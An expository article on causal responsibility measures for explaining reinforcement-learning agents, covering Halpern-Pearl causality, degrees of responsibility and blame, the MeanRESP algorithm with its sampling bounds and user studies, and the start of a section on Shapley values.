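# Responsibility-based explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

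## What a reinforcement-learning agent decides and what responsibility measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. The agent may, for example, drive a car or carry parcels through a warehouse. Each action leads to a new situation in which it must act again, often hundreds of times before anything happens that a person would care about. If a parcel goes missing, its owner may ask which of those actions lost it. If a car brakes for no visible reason, a passenger may ask what in the surroundings caused that single action. Responsibility measures score each candidate cause by how much it contributed to the event. Responsibility here means causal contribution and does not imply guilt.

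### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a probability distribution over starting states. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the expected immediate reward for that step. The process is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A state often consists of several variables, called state features. For a car, these might be its speed, its lane and its distance to the truck in front.

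The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. One run from a start state to an end is an episode, and the rewards in it add up to the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards step by step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones (a task that is sure to end can use γ = 1, which gives a plain sum). Since chance plays a part in the transitions, one policy can produce many different returns. The value function V(s) is their average, the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. A Q-value fixes the next action as well. It is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

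Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with the sum running over all next states s′.

An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest Q-value.

Q-values are forecasts that average over what might follow an action. The difference between two Q-values in the same state, called the value gap, can be used to score how much a choice matters. Responsibility, by contrast, concerns a past event in the actual circumstances.

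A delivery robot, for example, carries one parcel along a fixed route. At the first checkpoint, it can either check that the parcel is secure or skip the check. It then rolls down a corridor where it has no choice to make, and at a second checkpoint it can again check or skip. The parcel goes missing only if the robot skips both checks. The return is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if not, and nothing in the process is random. The robot could follow policy A, which always checks, or policy B, which never checks.

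### Explaining an action and explaining an outcome

Nashed and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that has been stopped behind a truck for a long time. The passenger cannot tell whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass, or broken. The event to explain is one action in one state, and the obvious possible causes are the features of that state. MeanRESP, for instance, is a responsibility score for state features. Nashed and colleagues build a second causal model in which rewards, transition probabilities and the values of later states can also cause an action.

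*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains the outcome of an episode. The candidate causes are the earlier actions of one or more agents, each of which may see only part of the state. Earlier states can also be candidate causes, either of the final outcome or of the agent's current action.

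The same decision can have very different roles in an explanation of the action and an explanation of the outcome. Under policy A, the robot checked at the second checkpoint because the policy always checks there, regardless of the parcel's weight or the check the robot had already done. The second check plainly has some part in explaining why the parcel arrived, although the robot had already checked once and the parcel would have arrived anyway. Saying how large a part requires a way to calculate what would have happened otherwise.

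### Structural causal models and interventions

Structural causal models supply that calculation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses models with exogenous and endogenous variables. The values of the exogenous variables come from outside the model and together make up the context. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes it from the other variables. The model of the robot needs three endogenous variables. C₁ is 1 if the robot checks at the first checkpoint and 0 if it skips, C₂ records the same for the second checkpoint, and P is 1 if the parcel arrives. The equation for P is P = max(C₁, C₂). The policy provides the equations for C₁ and C₂, which both equal 1 under A and 0 under B.

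An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value. The other equations stay the same, and solving them gives the result. Under policy B, intervening to set C₁ to 1 changes P from 0 to 1.

In the model of a single action that Nashed and colleagues use, the state features determine the state, and the state and the policy together determine the action. Changing the feature "truck ahead" by hand shows whether the car would still have stopped. The policy stays fixed, so the calculation concerns how this agent responds to its surroundings, not what it would have learned in different ones.

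A Markov decision process gives the probability of each next state, but not which state would have followed in this particular episode had the agent acted differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rewrite every random step as a fixed function of the previous state, the action and a noise variable. The noise values form the context. To find out what a different action would have led to, they change the action and rerun the episode with the same noise values.

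The rewriting is not unique. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, and the agent took one and succeeded. In one model, a coin flip determines both outcomes, and both actions succeed on heads and fail on tails, so the other action would have succeeded too. In another model, the action taken succeeds on heads and the alternative succeeds on tails, so the alternative would have failed. Both models reproduce the observed frequencies, but they always imply opposite outcomes for the action not taken. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model can strongly affect claims about causes. They use Gumbel-Max models, which exclude one type of unintuitive counterfactual. In a random environment, a responsibility score therefore depends partly on an assumption that observing the agent cannot confirm.

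### Why back-up causes defeat the but-for test

The oldest test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. For example, faulty brakes caused a crash if the car would not have crashed without them. The test works well under policy B. The parcel would have arrived if the robot had checked at either the first or the second point, so each skipped check is a but-for cause of the loss.

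Under policy A, neither check passes the but-for test, because either one alone would have saved the parcel. Yet it would be strange to say that the robot's checking had no part in the parcel's arrival. The same problem arises in court. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot an armed barrister. The post-mortem found that each of three wounds could have killed him, so by the but-for test no marksman's shot caused the death.

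Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Their idea is to apply the but-for test under a contingency, that is, with some other variables set by hand. For an actual cause they require three things:

1. The candidate cause and the event both happened.
2. Under some contingency the event depends on the candidate. Changing the candidate undoes the event, while leaving it as it was preserves the event, even if variables that lie between the two go back to their actual values.
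3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match may cause a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing does not count as a cause.

Under policy A, if C₂ is set to 0 as the contingency, the parcel arrives when C₁ is 1 and goes missing when C₁ is 0, so the first check is an actual cause. By symmetry, the second check is too.

A standard example shows why the clause about variables in between is needed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Removing Billy's throw as the contingency makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw, which is the right result. But removing Suzy's throw makes it depend on Billy's, even though his rock hit nothing. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If Suzy's throw is removed and the variable for Billy's rock is restored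 to its actual value, a miss, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the second condition.

Halpern later tightened the rule in his modified definition, which lets a contingency freeze variables only at the values they actually had. Under policy A, the second check took place, so it cannot be switched off, and neither check is a cause on its own. The two together are the cause, and each is a part of it. Under policy B, each skipped check is a cause in every version of the definition. Halpern says he knows of no way to prove any definition right, and he argues for his because of how it handles examples and because it requires less computation.

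For an agent that reacts to its own past, the choice of contingency can determine whether an action counts as a cause. Suppose a robot checks at the second point only if it skipped the first. It checks at the first, skips the second, and the parcel arrives. Had it skipped the first, it would have checked at the second and the parcel would still have arrived, so the first check fails the but-for test. If C₂ is held at its actual value of 0, the parcel's arrival depends on the first check. But in that contingency, a robot that skips the first check also skips the second, which violates its policy. If such contingencies are excluded as unreasonable, the first check is not a cause.

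Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a less clear-cut version, which Halpern also treats. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. Under Halpern and Pearl's definitions, the antidote caused the survival because the poison would have killed the victim without it, but most people would say the antidote was not a cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for the information each agent acts on. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for such cases changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with the maximum total change ranging from 50 to 112 per cent depending on the attribution method.

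### The degree of responsibility

All these definitions sort candidates into causes and non-causes. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the contingency into a scale. Let k be the smallest number of other variables whose values have to change before the event depends on the candidate. The degree of responsibility is then

1/(1 + k),

and it is 0 if the candidate is not a cause. A cause that is decisive as things stand has k = 0 and degree 1. The more back-ups stand behind it, the closer its degree comes to 0.

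Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner takes it by 6 to 5, any one of the six could have reversed the result by voting the other way. No other vote has to change, so each of them has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0. If the winner takes it by 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch, making the count 6 to 5, before a given voter's own vote can change the result. So k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes this in terms of criticality, with each supporter more critical to a narrow win than to a landslide.

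The robot's decisions come out as follows.

| Decision | Policy A: parcel arrives | Policy B: parcel goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | k = 1, degree 1/2 | k = 0, degree 1 |
| Corridor | degree 0 | degree 0 |
| Second checkpoint | k = 1, degree 1/2 | k = 0, degree 1 |

Under A, the outcome depends on either check only once the other is removed, which is one change. Under B, the outcome already depends on each skipped check. In the corridor, the robot had no other action available, so no contingency can make the outcome depend on what it did there. Chockler and Halpern also use degrees of responsibility to assess fault tolerance, since a system fails if a part with degree 1 fails. A degree of 1/2 for each check means that the delivery can still succeed without one of them.

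The two degrees under B add up to 2. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure does not divide a fixed total among the contributors. Lagnado and colleagues point out that courts similarly do not reduce a murderer's sentence because he had accomplices. In the siege, each marksman's shot has degree 1/3 because it would matter only if the other two held their fire. The barrister's act of aiming his gun at the police has degree 1 because, in Lagnado and colleagues' model, none of the marksmen would have fired without it. An early event on which everything later depends can therefore have a higher degree than the events that directly produced the result.

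The scale counts changes but ignores their size, which can give awkward results. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame (2014)* has an example in which one voter controls a block of votes and may split it. A second voter gets degree 1/2 because one change, splitting the block evenly, would make that voter decisive. The degree stays at 1/2 even if the block holds 1,000 votes and the second voter has only one.

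Any oddities in the underlying definition of cause also affect the scale. Halpern reports a case from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Under the definitions of 2001 and 2005, the two people who voted for B count as causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's supporters had voted for C instead, one of B's voters could have produced a tie by also switching to C. Since this requires eight other changes, each of B's voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/9 for a result they voted against. Halpern's modified definition avoids this.

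The degree of responsibility also depends on the model. With only the two throws and the bottle as variables, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a degree of 1/2. Adding variables for whose rock hits raises her degree to 1, because holding "Billy's rock does not hit" at its actual value requires no change. They note that this contingency has Billy, a perfect shot, throw and miss. Disallowing it returns her degree to 1/2. Whoever chooses the variables for an agent's episode makes the same sort of decision and should report it alongside the scores.

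Finding k can also take a lot of computation. An episode with n yes-or-no decisions has 2ⁿ combinations to consider, which is over a million when n is 20. The problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method, and Chockler and Halpern prove a higher level of difficulty for models whose variables can take more than two values.

### Blame, and how people judge

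The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define a separate quantity, the degree of blame, to account for what an agent believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the ten knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. If each thinks every rifle is equally likely to be loaded, all ten have blame 1/10. Likewise, a doctor who gives a fatal drug may bear full responsibility but no blame if nothing he knew suggested the danger, although a lawyer could argue that the relevant beliefs are those he ought to have had. Neither quantity settles moral questions, because both leave out the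 person's intentions and alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgment.

Psychologists have tested whether the scale matches ordinary judgement, which matters if the scores are meant to explain anything to people. In an early experiment, Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado put participants in teams whose result depended on the sum of the individual scores, on the weakest player or on the strongest. The credit and blame participants assigned correlated strongly with 1/(1 + k). But all players in a team had the same role, so participants might have been dividing the blame by the number of people who failed.

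Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, removed that ambiguity by giving the players unequal roles. A team of four won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. In the first experiment, 83 students rated each player's blame for a loss on a seven-point scale. When all four failed, A's blame averaged 5.55. When B alone succeeded, which made A's contribution unnecessary, it fell to 4.46, as the formula predicts. When C alone succeeded, the formula predicts a rise from 1/3 to 1/2, because A is closer to being decisive, but the average rating hardly changed (5.43). In the second experiment, with 61 students and an eleven-point scale, A's blame rose from 5.75 to 6.95 when C and D had both succeeded, so that a success by A would have won the game.

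Another, more systematic discrepancy was that when everybody failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although k is 2 for all four players. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people also notice how many ways there are to make a player decisive. There is only one way for A, which is for C and D to succeed, but there are two for D, because C has to succeed along with either A or B. They wrote a new formula that counts these ways and tested it on a different team structure with 40 participants. The original formula gives two of the players the same degree of responsibility, 1/2, but the one with more ways to become decisive received average blame of 19.25 out of 20, compared with 15.35 for the other. The sample was small, and one player's blame also fell where neither formula predicted a change.

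The new formula makes no difference for the two checks, because each can become decisive in only one way. Lagnado and colleagues work through a team game with the same structure, in which one success is enough to win. If two players succeed, each has responsibility 1/2 for the win, and if everyone fails, each has responsibility 1 for the loss. They also factor in how important a player seemed for the result before anyone had acted.

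In all of these experiments, several people each do one thing. Zultan and colleagues propose a future study of one person whose result depends on several of their own performances, such as a decathlete or a chef who cooks every course alone. An agent looking back over its own episode is much closer to the decathlete than to a team of people.

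## Which features of the current state are responsible for an action

A car may be standing still because of the truck ahead, the lack of a gap in the next lane or the colour of a traffic light. A passenger may want to know how much each feature contributed.

The same question comes up with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. If a bank's classifier rejects a loan application, the applicant will want to know which entries on the form led to the rejection. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score called RESP, which applies the idea behind the degree of responsibility to the features of the input. If a higher income alone would have reversed the decision, income is decisive. If reversing it would also have required a longer record of employment, income is still a cause but gets a lower score.

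A policy works much like a classifier, since it maps a state to one of a limited number of actions. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends RESP to agents. Its algorithm, MeanRESP, averages over many hypothetical changes to the state. Running it requires first specifying the variables and how they determine the action, which the paper does with two causal models.

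### Two causal models of a decision

The first model has three layers. The top layer holds the state features f₁ to fₙ, each with its current value. The second layer has one variable for each possible state s. Each variable is 1 if all the features have the values that define s, and 0 otherwise. The third layer has one variable for each pair of a state and an action. Each of these is 1 if the agent is in that state and the policy picks that action.

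Intervening on a feature puts the agent in a different state, and the fixed policy determines the action it would take there. The policy can be good or bad, and can come from a planning program or a neural network. If the features take a limited number of values, the answers are exact however complicated the transitions are. The 2022 version of this work left the model's context empty. The later version puts the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor in the context, but the equations don't use them, so the answers are the same.

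The second model represents the calculation that produced the policy. Its variables are the rewards R(s, a, s′), the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the state values V(s) and the resulting choices of action. Only the discount factor γ stays in the context. The main equation is the one an optimal policy has to satisfy:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

If someone changes a reward by hand, the values change, and the policy may change with them. An explanation from the first model has the form "the car stopped because there is a truck in front of it". An explanation from the second might be "the car stopped because the penalty for a collision is so large", which is a fact about the task and holds in every state.

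The second model needs access to the rewards and transition probabilities that the agent planned with. A neural network that maps states directly to actions does not expose them, and Nashed and colleagues doubt that results from such a network could be put into terms a user would understand. They also point out that neither model can explain why an action with random results had the result it did, only why the agent chose that action.

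Exact answers are harder to get from the second model. The values of two states can depend on each other, so the causal graph may contain loops. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, making a separate copy of each state for each step removes the loops. Nashed and colleagues prove that the resulting layered graph preserves the causal relationships behind the choice of action. For a task without a fixed end, they cut the graph off after a chosen number of steps and delete the links that would form loops, so the result is approximate. Rewards and probabilities are also continuous, so the program must first round them to a limited set of values.

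### A car with two reasons to brake

Suppose a car brakes if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road, and both are now true. Either feature alone would make the car brake, so changing only one would not change the action, and neither passes the but-for test.

The light and the pedestrian each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, as the robot's two checks do under policy A. Without the pedestrian, the braking would depend on the light, so k = 1 for the light. The same reasoning gives k = 1 for the pedestrian.

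In practice, features usually have more than two values. For example, the gap to the next car could be anything from zero to a hundred metres, and perhaps only a gap above 80 metres would have changed the action. The degree of responsibility is the same whether one alternative value changes the action or nearly all of them do, but MeanRESP distinguishes these cases.

### How MeanRESP works

The algorithm starts from the actual state and the action the policy picks there. It then takes the following steps:

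1. Choose a candidate set of features, X. It may contain one feature or several.
2. Choose a size k for the contingency, starting at 0. Go through every set W of k other features and every combination of values w that these features can take.
3. Check that the contingency leaves the action unchanged. Set W to w, keep X at its actual value and see what the policy does. Repeat this for every smaller part of the contingency, and discard the contingency if any part of it changes the action.
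4. With a contingency that passes, try every alternative value of X and count how many of them change the action. Divide the count by the number of values X can take.
5. Add up these fractions, then divide by the number of contingencies of size k (including the discarded ones) and by 1 + k. If the result is above 0, X is a cause and the result is its score. If it is 0, go back to step 2 with the next larger k.

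As a formula, the score is

ρ(X) = 1/(1 + k) × 1/Nₖ × Σ c(W, w)/|D(X)|

where the sum runs over all contingencies of size k and Nₖ is their number. D(X) is the set of values that X can take, and c(W, w) is the number of alternative values of X that change the action under that contingency, or 0 if step 3 discarded it.

For the red light, the algorithm first tries k = 0. Turning the light green has no effect because the car still brakes for the pedestrian, so the result is 0. With k = 1, the algorithm also varies the only other feature, the pedestrian, who can be present or absent, so there are two contingencies. If the pedestrian is present, the light still makes no difference. If the pedestrian is absent, the car still brakes at red, so the contingency passes, and the car drives on at green. One of the light's two values therefore changes the action, which gives 1/2. Dividing by the two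 contingencies and by 1 + k = 2 gives 1/8.

| Situation | Feature | k | Degree of responsibility | MeanRESP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, pedestrian present | Light | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Red light, pedestrian present | Pedestrian | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Red light, road clear | Light | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Red light, road clear | Pedestrian | none | 0 | 0 |

Both measures rank the features in the same order, but their numbers mean different things. A feature with two values can have a MeanRESP score of at most 1/2, because the algorithm divides by two even though only one of the values is an alternative. A back-up halves the light's degree of responsibility but cuts its MeanRESP score to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

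MeanRESP can also score the light and the pedestrian together, which requires no contingency. Of the four combinations of values, only a green light with a clear road keeps the car from braking, so the pair scores 1/4, twice as much as either feature alone. Nashed and colleagues call any set with a score above 0 a "weak cause" and reserve "actual cause" for sets that contain no smaller cause. The pair is therefore not an actual cause, because each feature is already a cause alone. Halpern's modified definition would make the pair the cause instead, but MeanRESP does not cover that definition.

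### Choices that change the score

Several details of the calculation are optional, and Nashed and colleagues see no clear reason from first principles to prefer one setting to another. One such detail is step 4's division by the number of values, which they include because a feature with many values has more chances of having one that changes the action. Without this division, the red light and the pedestrian each score 1/4 instead of 1/8.

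Another option is to include larger contingencies even after a smaller one gives a positive result. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its text describes MeanRESP as counting contingencies of all sizes, but the printed algorithm stops at the first size that gives a positive result. A generalised version in the same paper continues and adds the results for the different sizes. If only the light is red, this raises the light's score from 1/2 to 5/8. Yet according to the text, counting all sizes lowers the scores of causes with small contingencies, which would be true if the generalised version averaged the results instead of adding them. Anyone who reports MeanRESP scores should therefore say which version produced them.

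The definition of cause makes a larger difference, because it can determine whether a feature counts as a cause at all. Step 3 follows Halpern and Pearl's updated definition of 2005, which tests every part of the contingency. Their original definition of 2001 tests only the contingency as a whole. For example, a car brakes if the light is red, or if the road is wet and another car is close ahead. The light is red, the road is wet and there is no car ahead. Under the original definition, the wet road is a cause of the braking, because with the contingency "green light and a car close ahead" the car brakes on a wet road and not on a dry one. The updated definition also tests "green light" alone. With only that change, the car does not brake even though the road is wet, so the contingency fails and the wet road is not a cause. Most people would probably agree that it is not a cause, since it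 played no part in what happened.

Nashed and colleagues compared the two definitions on 60 states in each of four simulated tasks. The scores had an average correlation of 0.80 in a highway driving task and 0.39 in Taxi, a small grid world in which a cab picks up and delivers passengers. An explanation usually names only the few highest-scoring features, and these lists also differed. For the highway task, where each list had seven features, an average of 1.9 features appeared on one list but not the other. The paper also compares both definitions with Shapley values, another way to attribute an action to features.

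### Running time and sampling

The exact algorithm soon becomes impractical. To score a single feature out of n, the program can leave each of the other n − 1 features alone or set it to any of its d values. That makes (1 + d)ⁿ⁻¹ contingencies. With eight features of 20 values each, there are about 1.8 billion, and step 3 may have to test over a hundred parts of a single contingency. Stopping early often saves much of this work, but not when the feature is no cause at all, because the program then has to go through every contingency to establish that the score is 0. For n variables with D possible combinations of values, Nashed and colleagues give a worst-case running time of

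2ⁿᐟ² × D × (2³ⁿᐟ⁴ + D)

when the program also considers every candidate set.

The sampled version, Monte Carlo MeanRESP, draws candidate sets, contingencies and alternative values at random instead of trying them all. If it draws κ candidate sets, η contingency sets for each, υ settings of their values and χ alternative values, and limits contingencies to at most b features, the running time is in the order of

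κ × η × υ × b × (2ᵇ + χ).

The user now chooses the number of samples. The term 2ᵇ remains because the program tests every part of each contingency it draws, so large contingencies still take a lot of computation.

Sampling can cause two kinds of error. It could miss a cause, or it could get a score wrong. It cannot invent a cause, because the score rises above 0 only when the program has found a contingency and an alternative value that meet the definition. Mahmud, Nashed and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Causal Responsibility for Explaining Autonomous Behavior*, were the first to analyse these error rates, and the 2025 paper includes proofs. If the true score is ρ, the chance of missing the cause after n independent samples is at most

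(1 − ρ)ⁿ.

A cause with a score of 1/8, like the red light with a pedestrian present, has at most a 7 per cent chance of being missed after 20 samples and about a 0.1 per cent chance after 50. Weak causes take longer to find, and one with a true score of 0.01 still has up to a 37 per cent chance of being missed after 100 samples.

A second bound covers the size of the error. If m is the number of features outside the candidate set, the probability that the estimate is off by √(ερ) or more is at most

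2e^(−εn/3m).

If a feature has a true score of 0.5 and there are seven other features, this bound requires about 15,500 samples to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95 per cent probability. Far fewer seem to be enough in practice, as Nashed and colleagues saw very few significant changes after roughly 2,000 samples across the four simulated tasks.

The running-time experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft with up to eight state features and four possible actions has to land safely. The policy was a neural network. The experiment varied the number of features from 2 to 8 and the number of values per feature from 2 to 20, with 60 trials for each setting, on an ordinary laptop. The sampled version ran for 10,000 samples, and its running time was measured up to the last point at which the total error across all features fell below 0.01, so that a lucky early estimate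 did not count. The exact version's running time grew steeply with both the number of features and the number of values per feature, while the sampled version remained fast. The experiment scored only single features, which favours the exact version, so the gap should be wider for sets of features.

Estimated scores can be accurate while the ranking is still wrong. In a separate test on 60 Lunar Lander states, the estimated scores quickly came close to the exact ones, but the ranking took longer to settle because several features had nearly equal scores and a tiny error was enough to swap them. Such a swap can change an explanation that names the top four features. The top of the ranking usually settles first. In one example, a classifier predicted a label from the voting records of members of the US Congress, with 16 votes as features. MeanRESP ranked the two most responsible votes correctly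 after ten samples, the top three after 50 and the top five after 95.

### Whether people prefer these explanations

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies in which people from the United States and Canada watched short clips of a simulated car on a highway. Every explanation began with "The car did this because…" and then gave one or more reasons.

In the first study, 189 participants saw three clips and ranked seven explanations for each by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four came from the new framework and used state features, rewards, transition probabilities or future states as reasons. The other three came from older methods, which pick reasons by rules of thumb without a formal test for causes. The method by Elizalde and colleagues uses state features, the one by Khan and colleagues uses rewards, and the one by Wang and colleagues uses transition probabilities.

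People ranked the framework's explanations from current features and from future states highest, with no clear difference between the two. Elizalde's method came next, then the framework's explanations from rewards and from transitions (about equal), then Khan's method and finally Wang's. The p-values were below 0.0001, against a threshold of 0.0024 that allowed for the 21 comparisons. The test treats the rankings as independent, although each person ranked all seven explanations. The exact p-values may therefore be inaccurate, but the differences are probably too large for this to change the order.

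Nashed and colleagues conclude that people prefer causal explanations, because participants favored the causal version for each of the three types of reason that had an older counterpart. But the type of reason mattered at least as much as whether the explanation was causal. Participants ranked Elizalde's method, which has no formal test for causes, above the causal explanations that cited rewards or transition probabilities. The explanations based on future states tied for first place, and they do not come from a strict causal analysis either. The program looks several steps ahead and keeps the states that contribute most to the expected return, using a measure that Nashed and colleagues call a heuristic.

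People may also have preferred the causal method's explanations partly because they were more complete. In the paper's example, the older method's only reason for a lane change to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal method added that a collision in the left lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty, so it gave three reasons instead of one. A study that kept the number of reasons equal could show how much of the advantage comes from choosing the right ones.

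The second study, with 199 participants, tested whether people want different explanations in different roles. One group read that they were passengers with no control over the car. The other read that they were drivers who could ask to take over at any time by pressing a key. Each person watched eight clips, each with one explanation from the new framework, and rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation increased their trust, whether it improved their understanding and whether it was necessary.

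The two groups differed significantly only in their ratings of explanations from future states (p = 0.005, with a threshold of 0.0125). The difference for rewards was not significant (p = 0.06). Ratings of trust, understanding and necessity were correlated, with coefficients between 0.64 and 0.69 overall. The most common answer was "somewhat agree". Participants in the driver's role also said whether they would take over after each explanation. They chose to take over least often after explanations from state features and most often after those from rewards. Age, gender and driving habits made no detectable difference in either study.

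Every clip in the second study came with an explanation, so the study cannot show how much the explanations improved trust compared with no explanation. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported trust is a weak measure and that the simulation was not very realistic. Participants may also like an explanation that gives them the wrong idea of what the car will do next, and Nashed and colleagues leave for later work whether explanations help people predict this correctly.

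### States that cannot occur

MeanRESP tries every combination of feature values, whether or not it could occur. The first causal model has no equations linking one feature to another, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. In the lane-change example, one feature is the time until a collision in the left lane, which on a real road depends on how fast the cars are going. In the model, the car's speed can double while the time to collision stays at two seconds.

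Nashed and colleagues mention that Elizalde's method considers altered states even if the agent could not reach them from its current state. MeanRESP does too, as one of their own examples shows. A robot moves around a grid, and its state includes its location, the number of steps until it breaks down, and whether its location is normal, hazardous or suitable for repairs. At one normal location it moves up. The most responsible feature is that the location is normal, with a score of 0.50, ahead of the location itself with 0.26, because the robot would have stopped for repairs if the location had been suitable. But as far as the map shows, each location has a fixed type, so the robot could never find a repair station there.

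The explanation "It moved on because there was nowhere to make repairs" still makes sense for the robot, and it correctly describes the policy. Impossible states are a bigger problem when the policy is a neural network. The network will produce an action for an impossible combination of features, but it never had to act in such a state during training, so there is no reason to expect that action to be sensible. MeanRESP gives that action the same weight as any other.

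Excluding impossible states can also change which features count as causes. Suppose the car reads both the traffic light and the pedestrian signal, which shows "walk" exactly when the car's light is red. The car brakes if the light is red or the signal shows "walk". If every combination is allowed, each feature has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But when only combinations that occur are allowed, neither feature can change without the other, so the pair becomes the cause, with a degree of 1.

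The sampled version could draw only from realistic states, but Nashed and colleagues describe choosing what to sample from as the main practical challenge. They already have a way to keep changes to transition probabilities consistent. If a robot slips with the same probability everywhere on a grid, the program changes that one probability and uses it to recalculate all the transitions. Similar rules for state features would solve much of the problem and reduce the computation, but someone would have to write them for each task or learn them from data.

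### Which variables may count as causes

Nashed and colleagues use a house fire to illustrate how to sort variables into possible causes and context. A fire needs oxygen, but oxygen isn't the explanation people are looking for, so it goes into the context. For an agent, it is often less obvious which group a variable belongs in.

The explanation of an action depends on which variables are allowed to be causes. In three of the test cases, the grid robot is in the same location with the same rewards, and it moves left each time. When only rewards may be causes, the rewards for two of the four goals are responsible, with scores of 0.55 for goal 3 and 0.30 for goal 1. When only transition probabilities may be causes, the probability of ending up in a particular place after moving right scores 0.66, and the corresponding probability for moving left scores 0.56. When the program looks for influential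 future states, it finds those on the way to goal 1, although the robot is more likely to reach goal 2. Each answer is correct for the question asked, but the scores are not comparable across them. A transition probability with a score of 0.66 is not necessarily more important than a reward with a score of 0.55, because each calculation held the other variables fixed.

Whether a variable counts as a cause also depends on the range of values it can take. Nashed and colleagues let rewards vary between −100 and 100. The reward for goal 4 was already 100, so the program could only lower it, and lowering it did not change the action. With a wider range, this reward might have counted as a cause.

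In one test case, the robot earns a small reward for each repair instead of a small penalty. It still moves left, but the reward for goal 1 is no longer a cause, because the robot now plans to go to a repair station and stay there, collecting the reward repeatedly. Nashed and colleagues present this as a case in which the method exposes a badly designed objective. That is fair, but the scores don't show the flaw directly. The only cause listed is the reward for goal 3, so someone has to notice that goal 1 has disappeared from the list and work out why.

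Even if only state features may be causes, their responsibility scores depend on how the state is divided into features. Suppose the braking car detects pedestrians with a camera and a laser scanner, and records the two results as separate features. It brakes if the light is red or if either sensor reports a pedestrian. With a red light and a pedestrian on the road, two features now have to change before the light makes a difference. The light's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and its MeanRESP score from 1/8 to 1/24, although the road, the light and the car's behaviour have not changed. A developer can avoid this by combining the two sensor readings into one feature before computing any scores, but only if someone has noticed that both sensors report the same thing.

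## Shapley values for an agent's actions, results and predictions

The degree of responsibility and MeanRESP are both based on changes that would undo the agent's action, while Shapley values divide up a total. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proved that there is only one way to divide what a group of players achieves together if the division must meet certain fairness conditions. If the state features are the players and the agent's decision is what they achieve, his formula gives each feature a share of the decision.

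### Dividing a total among players

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) introduces the Shapley value formula with a parliament of 100 members. Two large parties have 49 seats each and a small one has 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so no party can win alone but any two can win together. If the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the second to join always turns a defeat into a win. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their different numbers of seats.

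Let v(C) be what a coalition C achieves, here 1 for a win and 0 for a defeat. The Shapley value of player i is the average amount that i adds on joining, taken over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain i, where |C| is the number of players in C and n is the total number of players. The factorial coefficient is the fraction of player orderings in which exactly the members of C come before i.

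Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v(all players) − v(no players).
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Linearity:** if a new game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum.
- **Nullity:** a player who never adds anything gets 0.

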